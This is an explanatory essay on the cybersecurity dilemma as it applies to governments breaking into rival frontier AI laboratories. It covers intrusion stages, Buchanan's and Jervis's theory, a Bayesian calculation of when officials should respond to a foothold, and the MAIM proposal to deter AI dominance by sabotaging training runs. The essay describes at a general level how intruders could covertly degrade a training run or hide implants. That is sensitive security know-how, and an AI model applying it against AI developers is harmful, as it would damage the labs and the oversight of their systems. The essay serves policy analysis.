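# The cybersecurity dilemma in monitoring rival AI laboratories

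## Why states watch foreign AI laboratories, and how an intrusion works

The cybersecurity dilemma is a problem in international relations that arises when states break into one another's computer networks for their own protection. A state that enters a rival's network only to learn what the rival is doing needs much the same access as one that intends to steal or destroy something. A rival that finds the intruder may therefore prepare for an attack that nobody had planned. Ben Buchanan named the problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). States have since gained reason to enter the networks of AI laboratories too. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. One of them, Frank Cilluffo, said that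 China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, testified at the same hearing.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is four months into its largest training run. An engineer reviewing logins notices that a maintenance contractor's account has been active while the contractor's staff were asleep. Investigators trace the account to a small program hidden on one of the machines that manage the run. For eleven weeks, the program has copied records of the run's progress and sent them abroad through rented computers in two other countries. As far as anyone can tell, it has altered nothing, but the account has permission to stop the run and change the data going into it.

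The company calls its government, and officials there must decide what the intruder is trying to do. The intruder could be a foreign service monitoring a competitor, a thief waiting for the finished model, or a saboteur waiting for an order. The officials are not yet sure which state is behind it. They may evict the intruder and send a protest if they decide it is espionage, but if they decide it is sabotage, they may want to act before the order comes.

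### What a rival government wants to know

A frontier AI laboratory is a company or institute that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are close to random when training starts. Computers feed the model text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers that provide electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The finished weights are the model, so anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for the training.

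A rival government wants to know four things about a foreign AI laboratory. The first is the scale of its computing, which Anthropic, in an essay on competition between the United States and China, calls the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. The second is how far the current training run has come and whether it is going well. The third is what the laboratory's finished but unreleased models can do. The fourth is whether AI is doing the laboratory's AI research. If it is, each model helps to build the next, and an accurate estimate of the laboratory's lead may be badly wrong within months.

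*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defense act, requires the Pentagon to form a committee of senior officials. Among its duties is to assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts across a wide range of fields. The same act, Lawfare notes, requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

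In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, North Carolina congressman Harrigan (2026) proposed going further. His amendment would create a permanent cell in the Defense Department to monitor Chinese progress toward AGI and keep a classified database of military AI programs, key people and expected dates. It would also require the department to rank levels of AGI to steer intelligence collection, and to include AI that can do AI research among the capabilities it describes. The cell would also look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI systems that the United States could exploit. A Chinese official reading the proposal would see the same office assigned to monitor AI progress and to search for weaknesses.

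A state can learn a good deal about the scale of a rival's computing without entering any network. Satellites can photograph data centers, which are large and draw a great deal of power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests estimating their consumption from grid data, following chip smuggling and keeping lists of the most important researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds tracing payments for chips and other components. It estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to chip design and manufacture, which is few enough to track. Power draw may also reveal whether a data center is developing AI or only running it for users, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

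These methods provide much weaker evidence about how a run is going, what an unreleased model can do, or how much of the research AI carries out. That information is in logs, test results and internal messages. A government can look for it by recruiting or interviewing researchers and by intercepting communications, both of which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends for detecting forbidden projects. It can also break into a laboratory's computer systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists obtaining models, possibly by espionage, and testing them as one way governments might learn about AI projects. A treaty would not remove the motive to monitor rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty and expects every party to keep checking the others independently out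 of concern for its own security.

DeepSeek shows the limits of watching a laboratory from outside. Its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, surprised senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. The article argues that there were warning signs. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, describing its pursuit of AGI and its large new office, and its home city of Hangzhou offered AI developers up to $34.2 million a year toward computing costs. But these signs were identified in hindsight, and they showed only that DeepSeek was an ambitious firm in a very large industry, not that its next model would rival OpenAI's o1. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that later progress also surprised intelligence agencies, as Chinese and Japanese models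 closed in faster than they had anticipated.

Governments can also overestimate their rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress toward an atomic bomb had driven the project's incautious pace. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* draws a parallel with AI and adds that Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese AI. A government may cut corners on safety to stay ahead if it overestimates a rival, or fall behind with no time to adjust if it underestimates one. The Washington Times (2025) described preventing technological surprise as key to the CIA's preparations for advanced AI. That aim is defensive, and a state could break into a foreign laboratory to pursue it without intending to harm the laboratory.

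### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer network, whatever its purpose. Security specialists divide it into stages. BCS's *Using the cybersecurity kill chain for attack and defence*, for example, describes a "kill chain" in which the attacker studies the target, builds and delivers malicious software, installs it, and controls it remotely. Within the victim's network, the intruder enters, spreads, hides, establishes lasting access, and then either collects information or causes damage.

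An intruder needs a weakness and a way to reach it. Owens, Dam and Lin, who edited a 2009 study of cyberattack for the US National Research Council, distinguish remote access, usually over the internet, from close access, in which an agent or a supplier plants something on or near the machine. The weakness may be a flaw in software or hardware, a careless setting, an employee who can be tricked or blackmailed, or an outside service provider. The contractor's account in the hypothetical case is an example of the last kind.

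Intruders seldom break directly into the computers they are after. They might start from an office computer, map the network, gather more passwords and permissions, and move from system to system until they reach those that run the training, hiding throughout. The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014) explains that spies hide because stolen information is more useful while its owner is unaware of the theft, just as a stolen card number is worth little once the bank has blocked it. Attackers hide to keep the victim from preparing, so concealment doesn't reveal whether an intruder means to spy or to attack.

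Next the intruder secures a way back in, called standing access, so that a changed password or a restarted machine does not end the operation. A single hidden entry point is called a foothold. Michael Warner writes in *Intelligence in Cyber—and Cyber in Intelligence* that an implant, a program left behind on a machine, can collect secrets for weeks, months or years. Warner was the historian of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense arm.

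Collection and damage differ only from this stage on. An intruder collecting information copies or observes it without changing anything, while one doing damage deletes or alters data or disables systems. According to Owens and colleagues, both require a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, which is whatever the intruder's program does once inside. Only the payload differs, and even that difference may not last, since one payload can have several functions and its operators can update it remotely as long as they have a channel to it. Investigators who take such a program apart can learn what it does at present, but not what its operators might send it later.

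Most intruders, however, are spies. According to the National Research Council, nearly all actual incidents by 2014 had involved copying rather than damage, so officials who find a foothold and know nothing else should guess espionage. But that figure covers everything from medical records to blueprints, and it is a weaker guide to a target that a rival might badly want to stop. It also doesn't show whether an intruder who is copying files now will do damage later. The council notes in the same chapter that a single operation can have a spying phase and an attack phase, and that intruders sometimes leave an implant behind for a future attack.

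### Why access comes long before its use

An intruder ordinarily has the advantage, because the defender has to succeed every time while the intruder can keep trying until one attempt works. But the National Research Council says in a footnote that this advantage may shrink considerably for an intruder who must succeed on a particular timetable, because a deadline limits the number of tries. A government that waited for a crisis before trying to enter a rival's laboratory would face such a deadline. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly lists the time an attack takes as an advantage for the defender and the choice of when to strike as an advantage for the attacker.

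Learning about the target also takes time. The full 2009 National Academies study lists intelligence as part of the support that a successful cyberattack requires. Anyone planning to disrupt a training run would have to learn which machines control it, how closely the staff watch it and how quickly they could restart it from a saved copy. A would-be saboteur therefore spends the early months collecting intelligence, as a spy would.

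Intruders also have reason to break in early and stay hidden, whether they want to follow a training run's progress or sabotage it, because they can do neither once the run has ended. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal under which states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, would require this kind of access well in advance. Defenders are therefore likely to discover footholds in calm periods, when the timing doesn't help them tell whether the intruder plans to observe or sabotage.

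### The security dilemma

The pattern predates computers. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) described how it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them. Even when no group is an aggressor, each fears attack and gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the original fear.

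Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the steps a state takes for its own security reduce the security of others, whereas a person who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. His military example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but adds that the Germans knew their colonies and trade would be vulnerable to the British navy in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

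Jervis argues that the dilemma is less severe when defense has the advantage over offense and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Intrusion meets neither condition well, because breaking in usually takes few resources compared with keeping intruders out, and a foothold for watching resembles a foothold for attack.

A state's margin for error also matters. Jervis argues that states able to survive a surprise need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace. He illustrates this with the American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash program thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a time, while advocates foresaw near-certain catastrophe if it did. People now disagree in much the same way about AI, and officials who believe that a short lead could be decisive will find it far harder to wait when they discover an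 intruder in their country's leading laboratory. But attribution, the judgment of who carried out an intrusion and on whose orders, is slow, and Owens and colleagues warn that cutting the investigation short may well make errors in the response more likely.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether governments actually behave this way. Theory such as Herz's and Jervis's can show that two states with peaceful aims could still alarm each other into a conflict, but not how often they do. Technical studies can work out what an intruder with a given level of access could read, copy or change, but they can't establish what any government intends. A well-documented case proves that a state did gain such access and records how the victim responded, though the known cases include only intrusions that someone discovered and chose to publish.

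As of 2017, Warner knew of no cyber operation that had escalated a crisis into war. In 1998, during a diplomatic crisis with Iraq, American observers suspected Iraqi involvement in an intrusion that turned out to be the work of an Israeli hacker and two American teenagers. This did not lead to war either. Warner's finding is evidence against the more alarming readings of the dilemma, but it predates the contest over frontier AI.

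War games and survey experiments can present many people with the same discovery and vary one detail at a time. This is the best way to isolate a cause, but the participants do not face the consequences of their decisions. Treaty history shows the terms on which rivals have agreed to tolerate surveillance. The main precedent is the reconnaissance satellite, which could photograph a missile silo but could not disable the missile.

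## The argument that spying and preparing an attack look the same

Buchanan bases his argument about the cybersecurity dilemma on three premises. States that want the option of a cyberattack have to break into the target's network long before they attack. States that only want to defend themselves also benefit from breaking into other states' networks. And the victim has reason to fear any intrusion into an important network. If all three are true, two states that wish each other no harm can still end up in a confrontation. Buchanan had governments and their militaries in mind, and AI laboratories fit some of his premises better than others.

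### Attackers have to arrive early

A state can design and test most weapons at home, but *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) explains that cyberattackers have to do much of their work inside the target's network, and that what they build there often works only against that network. The US military calls this work operational preparation of the environment. It is also called pre-positioning, which means gaining standing access in peacetime to be able to disrupt a system later.

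Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, followed months and perhaps years of spying on Iranian networks, and it would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of Saudi Aramco and the Sands Casino before they attacked. Only crude attacks need no such preparation, as when Iranian hackers flooded American banks with internet traffic in 2012 and did little harm.

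This premise applies well to a training run, since a saboteur would first have to learn how the laboratory runs it. It applies less well to a government willing to use force openly, which could cut off a data center's electricity without entering the laboratory's network.

Buchanan also holds that an intruder with standing access can wait indefinitely before using it. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University disputes this in Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book. She points out that the longer intruders wait, the more likely someone is to find them, and that the target may change its computers in ways that make the access useless. An AI laboratory that rebuilds its systems between models would force a saboteur to break in again each time.

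### Defenders have reason to break in too

In the 2000s the US National Security Agency (NSA) was trying to stop a group of Chinese hackers it code-named BYZANTINE CANDOR. Buchanan reconstructs the episode from a document that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency's network defenders asked its hackers for help, and the NSA hackers broke into machines that the Chinese group used as relays, then into five of the computers from which it launched its operations. They found information about the group's future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, along with the source code of its new tools. American defenders could use this to recognize and block the next attempt.

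The operation's purpose was defensive, but the Chinese could hardly have known that. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what they would have thought if they had discovered it.

An AI laboratory fits this premise less well because it is not a hacking unit. An intruder there would mostly learn how far a competitor has got, which protects the intruder's country only in a broad sense. Slayton thinks Buchanan defined the motive too narrowly, because states break into networks for their security in general and for economic and military gain. The United States and Israel, for example, entered Iran's nuclear networks because they feared an Iranian bomb, not to protect their own computers.

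Her criticism makes the argument easier to extend to AI, since avoiding a technological surprise now counts as a reason to intrude. But it also makes the intrusion harder to call defensive. A government would learn from notes on a rival's training methods that it was behind, and its own laboratories would use them to catch up. The original premise fits best when an unreleased model is good at finding flaws in software. A rival's network defenders would then want to know what the model can do for much the same reason that the NSA wanted the Chinese group's tools.

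### Why the victim fears an intruder who only watches

In the physical world, a spy is usually easy to tell from an attacking force. Brown (2015) observes in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* that soldiers normally carry heavier weapons and come in larger numbers. Most cyber operations of any type, however, begin with secret or unauthorized access.

Crude damage requires no more access than spying does. Buchanan notes that the attackers who erased data at Aramco, Sony and Sands had no more access than a defensive intruder would have. An intruder's purpose can also change without any outward sign. Buchanan and Cunningham cite some evidence that the hackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine began by spying and only later turned to attack. So even a victim who could establish that an intruder was there for defense would have a potential adversary inside the network. *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity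 Dilemma* (Peters, 2021), a review of the book, quotes Buchanan making this point at length.

According to Buchanan, how alarmed the victim will be depends on how much its leaders trust the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. A government that regards AI as decisive would consider an AI laboratory's training computers highly critical, whereas other governments would see them as a technology company's property.

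*Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage* gives the example of an intruder in a defense manufacturer's network, who might be stealing data, attacking the weapons the firm makes, or arranging access for a later attack. An AI company's security staff would face the same uncertainty, and one possibility would be theft of the finished model. But in Buchanan's argument the victim is a state, which finds the intruder, interprets the intrusion and decides how to respond. When a company finds the intruder, it has fewer options, because Buchanan notes that the law forbids companies to hack back. The company can evict the intruder and repair its systems, but it has to go to its government for anything more.

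This division of labor could ease tensions or worsen them. A company that evicts an intruder quietly, perhaps to avoid worrying its investors, gives its government nothing to respond to. If the company does report the intrusion, officials have to judge it from a secondhand account of machines they don't run. Buchanan and Cunningham warn that even within a government, intrusions that specialists consider routine may alarm senior officials who know less about computers, and that the specialists may not be present when those officials decide. A private company's specialists are further removed from those decisions because they work outside the government.

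### Why the usual remedies work poorly in networks

Jervis's two conditions for a milder security dilemma correspond to two variables, one of which is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis divides the balance into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defense can offset a dollar spent on attack, which affects arms races. The second is whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which affects how dangerous a crisis will be.

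The other variable is distinguishability, or whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those it would need to attack. If they do, a peaceful state can arm itself without alarming anyone, and its neighbors will get some warning if it starts preparing to attack. Jervis calls the situation doubly dangerous when offense has the advantage and defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones, because peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reason to strike first.

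His example of a helpful distinction is the missile submarine. A state that expects to be attacked wants missiles at sea, where they would survive for use in retaliation. But these missiles are of little use for destroying the other side's missile submarines, because the hard part is finding them, which takes separate equipment. A country that wanted to look peaceful could build the missiles but little of the equipment for hunting submarines.

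Network intrusion offers no such clear division, but Buchanan and Cunningham list several clues that an intruder may be preparing an attack. An intrusion that began shortly before a crisis may be meant to influence it. One that is easy to find may belong to someone who intended to use it at once and didn't bother to hide it. Small test attacks, or a burst of communication with the code left inside the network, may also point to an attack. None of these clues is conclusive, since routine spying can produce them too and an attack can come without them.

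The type of network can also help distinguish spying from preparing an attack. A power station's control systems, for instance, hold little worth spying on, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. This clue is weak at an AI laboratory, where the machines that train the models also hold many of the records a spy would want.

The remedy is weaker still because Jervis was thinking of defenses such as forts and minefields, which a state builds on its own territory and which don't alarm a neighbor who recognizes them. A defensive intrusion takes place inside the victim's networks, so even a victim who recognizes that the intruder is only observing has to worry about what the intruder will do later.

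Scholars dispute whether offense has the advantage in networks. Buchanan stresses in his book that distance protects nobody online and that owners of old computers often cannot fix the flaws in them. Slayton replies that the question makes no sense for cyberspace as a whole. A physically isolated network in a hostile country is far harder to enter and remain in than one connected to the internet, and well-run organizations can defend themselves more cheaply. The balance therefore has to be worked out for each pair of adversaries. Buchanan agrees in his response, but adds that leaders act on what they believe the balance to be, and that American and Chinese officials widely believe it favors the attacker. Slayton had already remarked that officials who say so are often asking for more authority and money, and that security firms profit from the same anxiety.

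For AI laboratories her point is encouraging, because a company can shift the balance by protecting itself better. Jervis's question about striking first is less encouraging, because he observed that states are tempted to use vulnerable weapons before the enemy can destroy them. A foothold becomes vulnerable once the defenders start looking for it, and a saboteur who sees them getting close may have to act or lose the chance. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes a similar pressure on the victim's side, where a nuclear-armed state that fears for its deterrent may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them. He also warns that such a state could mistake cyber espionage for a cyberattack. An AI laboratory's government would not face the same pressure to use a training run, because a training run is not a means of retaliation.

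States might instead try to signal that they mean no harm. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that they can do this without endangering themselves only when offense and defense are distinct and neither has the advantage. Buchanan and Cunningham point out that intruders who announced which networks they were in, and why, would help the victim remove them. Even a sincere promise only to watch would carry little weight, since the intruder could use the same access to attack if its government changed its mind.

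### A calculation of when to respond

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows that a government can respond to espionage as though it were an attack without having panicked or misread the evidence.

Suppose that the officials in the hypothetical case of the contractor's account start from the view that a foreign state operating against the laboratory is collecting information with a probability of 90% and preparing an attack with a probability of 10%. The company then finds the foothold. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of attack preparation:

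P(attack | foothold) = P(foothold | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(foothold | attack) × P(attack) + P(foothold | collection) × P(collection)]

If a foothold of this kind is equally likely in either case, say 80%, the result is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72), or 10%. The officials now know that someone is there, but the foothold gives them no evidence about the reason.

The defenders can make two mistakes. They can respond needlessly to a spy, which causes a loss of K from diplomatic damage and any retaliation, or fail to answer an attack in time, which causes a loss of L. If the probability of attack preparation is p, the expected loss is pL from waiting and (1 − p)K from responding. This assumes, for simplicity, that correct decisions cause no loss. Responding is therefore better when p is greater than K ÷ (K + L).

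With K at 10 and L at 20, the threshold is 33%. The expected loss is 2 from waiting and 9 from responding, so the officials wait. If L is 100, the threshold drops to 9%. The expected loss from waiting rises to 10, so they respond, even though they believe espionage is nine times as likely as attack preparation. Officials who believe a short lead in AI could be decisive will set L very high.

Evidence that distinguishes attackers from spies would help. Suppose that investigators look for code that could corrupt the training data, and that 60% of attackers' footholds contain it but only 10% of spies' do. Finding the code raises the probability of attack preparation to 40%, and finding none lowers it to about 5%. After either result, the officials' decision would no longer depend on whether L was 20 or 100.

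But attackers who know what investigators look for can leave the damaging code out until they need it. If only 12% of their footholds contain it, finding the code raises the probability that an intruder is preparing an attack to about 12%, and finding none leaves it at just under 10%, so the clue no longer affects the decision.

| What investigators find | Probability of attack preparation | If L = 20 (threshold 33%) | If L = 100 (threshold 9%) |
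|---|---|---|---|
| A foothold and nothing more | 10% | Wait | Respond |
| Damaging code, when 60% of attackers carry it | 40% | Respond | Respond |
| No damaging code, when 60% of attackers carry it | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| Damaging code, when 12% of attackers carry it | 12% | Wait | Respond |
| No damaging code, when 12% of attackers carry it | 10% | Wait | Respond |

The officials might respond even if they could prove that the intruder was currently only spying. If they thought there was a 5% chance that the spy would later receive orders to attack, they would respond once L reached 200, where the threshold is 4.8%.

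The calculation understates the case for restraint because it treats responding as a single step with serious drawbacks. A real victim can start by evicting the intruder, which has few. If eviction removes the danger four times out of five, an L of 100 falls to an expected 20, and the officials no longer have good reason to go further. Keeping clean copies of a half-trained model would have a similar effect, because a laboratory that can restart from last week's copy loses less to sabotage. Buchanan's remedies begin with better basic defenses, followed by closer relations between the main powers and gestures of goodwill that require some sacrifice, such as revealing newly discovered software flaws so that the software's makers can fix them.

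Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government might react to finding an intruder during a crisis between great powers, which correspond roughly to different values in the calculation. The government may decide that the threat is serious and strike, as the cybersecurity dilemma predicts. It may use force mainly for other reasons. It may dismiss the intrusion because it thinks cyberattacks do little damage, in which case L is small. Or it may take the threat seriously but hold back because a war would be too damaging, in which case K is large.

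A crisis can also raise p before anyone has examined the intrusion, because the adversary's other actions already look hostile. If the officials had started at 35% instead of 10%, they would have responded even with L at 20. Doubt about the culprit makes a response less likely. Nina Kollars, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues, points out that skilled hackers move in and out of government service, and that a state may hesitate to escalate when it cannot tell whether another government was behind an intrusion. Responding against the wrong country would make K larger still.

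### Whether states tolerate intrusion as ordinary spying

Many scholars think Buchanan exaggerates the danger. In Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, Joshua Rovner of American University argues that most of what states do to one another in cyberspace is a contest between intelligence services, which try to steal information, protect their own and corrupt the other side's. Such contests are old and can continue indefinitely. They have always included some sabotage, and services have always put assets in place that might be useful in a war. On this view, a government that finds a foothold in its networks faces a familiar problem and has familiar ways of dealing with it. In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal similarly expects both Washington and Beijing to treat cyber espionage as a constant in their relationship.

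Rovner writes, however, that sabotage of critical infrastructure would bring new risks, which may be why states have prepared for it without going further. He asks how states can compete without triggering a military crisis. The same question would apply to a leading AI laboratory if its government came to regard it as critical infrastructure.

Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto makes a more detailed case in his review in Nye and colleagues. He accepts that states have strong reasons to break in, but not that intrusions therefore tend to escalate. He argues that a failed attack reveals the methods that made the spying possible, so an intruder who is learning a lot has good reason not to tamper with the controls. He also argues that finding an intruder can lead to concessions, because a victim who learns from the intrusion that it would lose a war, or that the other side cares more about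 the dispute, may prefer to settle. Lindsay notes that states which suffered disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns had done nothing, imposed sanctions or replied covertly, and he suggests that knowing about the dilemma may itself help to defuse it.

The argument that an intruder would lose a source of information by attacking is strong for most targets. At an AI laboratory, it would be strongest early in a training run, when months of useful information are still to come. Toward the end, less remains to be learned about that run, so a government that badly wanted to stop the model would lose less by attacking. It would still lose its view of the laboratory's next model, which may be enough to deter it.

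In his response, Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyberattack with a physical strike, but he pointed out that officials often describe spying in military terms. In the late 1990s, Russian hackers copied material from unclassified American networks in a campaign called Moonlight Maze, and the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war." Buchanan worries that leaders will one day discover such spying during a crisis and be less patient.

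Lindsay's deeper complaint is that research on cybersecurity has struggled to get from what is technologically possible to what is politically probable. The calculation above has the same limitation. A deductive argument can show that a harmful response does not require malice or stupidity on either side, and it can identify conditions that make one more likely, such as a high L and clues that an attacker can suppress. But it cannot supply the numbers to put into the calculation. The 10% in the example is invented, and officials who started from 1% would wait even with L at 100. Years of restraint do not refute the argument either, because its defenders can always say that the threshold was never reached. It is therefore important to look closely at real cases, and Peters thinks the book's biggest shortfall is that Buchanan never follows one through from the point of view of the states involved.

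### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati object on different grounds, and they also reject the intelligence-contest view. Chesney and colleagues summarize their position as holding that networked computing connects everyone, so states are always in contact and always active. In *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, Harknett argues that states use linked series of cyber operations to make strategic gains without armed attack. If that is right, a victim who takes a foothold for the start of a war has usually misread a move in a continuing competition that both sides keep below the level of war.

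US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of this kind, called persistent engagement, under which it contests adversaries continuously, including outside American networks. Buchanan and Cunningham trace how the rules changed. A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required presidential approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant only to collect intelligence. Its drafters evidently saw that spying could provoke a serious reaction. President Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2018. A former deputy head of Cyber Command said changes in the law had also let the command do more pre-positioning against America's main competitors.

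Critics objected that the threshold of armed conflict is less clear than the command supposes. In a 2020 essay, General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, and his adviser Michael Sulmeyer wrote that they were confident they could manage the risk of escalation. They also explained that the United States had adopted the more aggressive policy partly "to prevent toeholds from turning into beachheads" in its own networks. That fear is reasonable, and Buchanan expects other governments to feel it about American toeholds in their networks.

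The evidence for persistent engagement is stronger in ordinary times than in a crisis. According to the Atlantic Council, the record suggests that day-to-day cyber campaigns can proceed without escalating into armed conflict, but there is no evidence that this holds once two states are in a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) argues by deduction that cyber operations make such a crisis more likely to turn into war, and it disputes the common assumption that reversible cyber operations can help defuse one.

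Jervis came to a similar view about the importance of circumstances. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) proposes asking how cyber capabilities escalate conflicts under particular geopolitical conditions, rather than whether they do so in general. Serious crises matter most but are the rarest of these conditions. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the last one between the United States and China had been the 2001 collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane, several years before either country began building its offensive cyber forces.

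## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and the standing access it needs

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The proposal would make intrusion part of an open threat. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

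### How the threat would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states would rather sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, than wait for it to succeed. According to the paper, a state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that it could overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Other states could not rely on a promise to use it peacefully, and they would also be in danger if its owner lost control of it. The paper also argues that these states could carry out the sabotage, because the largest data centers are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

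They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into an overwhelming one.

MAIM deters by the prospect of failure, since rivals would disable the project while it was still under way, whereas MAD relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

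The attacks escalate in stages. Intelligence agencies first collect details of the project. Hackers or recruited insiders may then degrade the training run without anyone noticing. If that is not enough, the rival can launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, which the victim will notice. The next stage is physical strikes on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary. The last stage is wider hostilities.

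The paper also proposes measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would make the escalation ladder clear to one another, because each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge" to prevent anyone from misreading an attack. They would improve their cyberattacks to avoid having to use missiles, and build large data centers far from cities. They would also seek inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. That restraint would have a serious drawback, because a laboratory left open to sabotage by one foreign service is also open to theft by that service and others.

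### What the threat requires of intelligence services

To carry out the threat, a government would have to recognize a dangerous project early and disrupt it before it finished. Both give it a reason to maintain standing access to the laboratory's systems, since the best evidence of recursive self-improvement would be inside the laboratory, and a government that waited to break in might run out of time.

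The service would also need access to many laboratories, because it could not know in advance which one would make the breakthrough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, many with several sites, and more in allied countries. A Chinese service that took MAIM seriously would want footholds in most of them and would have to maintain them for years. Each additional foothold is another that defenders might find. Arnold expects infiltration to be much harder for American services in China.

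Hendrycks and Khoja regard such activity as normal, writing that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even when little is at stake. They may well be right, but a victim who expects this is less likely to treat a foothold as mere espionage. Officials who believed their rival had adopted MAIM would start from a much higher probability of attack than the 10% in the earlier calculation.

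A defender of MAIM could answer that finding a foothold wouldn't cause alarm if each government already knew that the other maintained access for sabotage, because the discovery would reveal nothing new about the other's policy. The victim still wouldn't know when sabotage might come, since the same hidden program could monitor the training run for another year or stop it tomorrow.

### Why a secret foothold makes a poor deterrent

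A foothold in a rival's network works only while the rival doesn't know where it is. A government that reveals one to make its threat believable will probably lose it, whereas a missile design works just as well after a test in front of foreign observers. If the government keeps the foothold secret, the rival may not believe it exists. Hendrycks and colleagues want readiness to be common knowledge, yet the cyberattacks they favor depend on software flaws and hidden access that the victim has not discovered.

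Ambiguity may be a partial solution. Other states know that missile submarines exist but not where they are. Similarly, a government with a record of successful operations might let its rivals assume that it is somewhere inside their laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this kind of ambiguity. They point out that American generals have suggested a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying the threshold, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid.

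In that example, however, everyone knows that American nuclear weapons work, and the doubt is about when the United States would use them. A rival may doubt that a foothold in its network exists at all. A laboratory that has just rebuilt its network may conclude that it has removed any intruders. If it is wrong, the intruders cannot correct it without revealing themselves.

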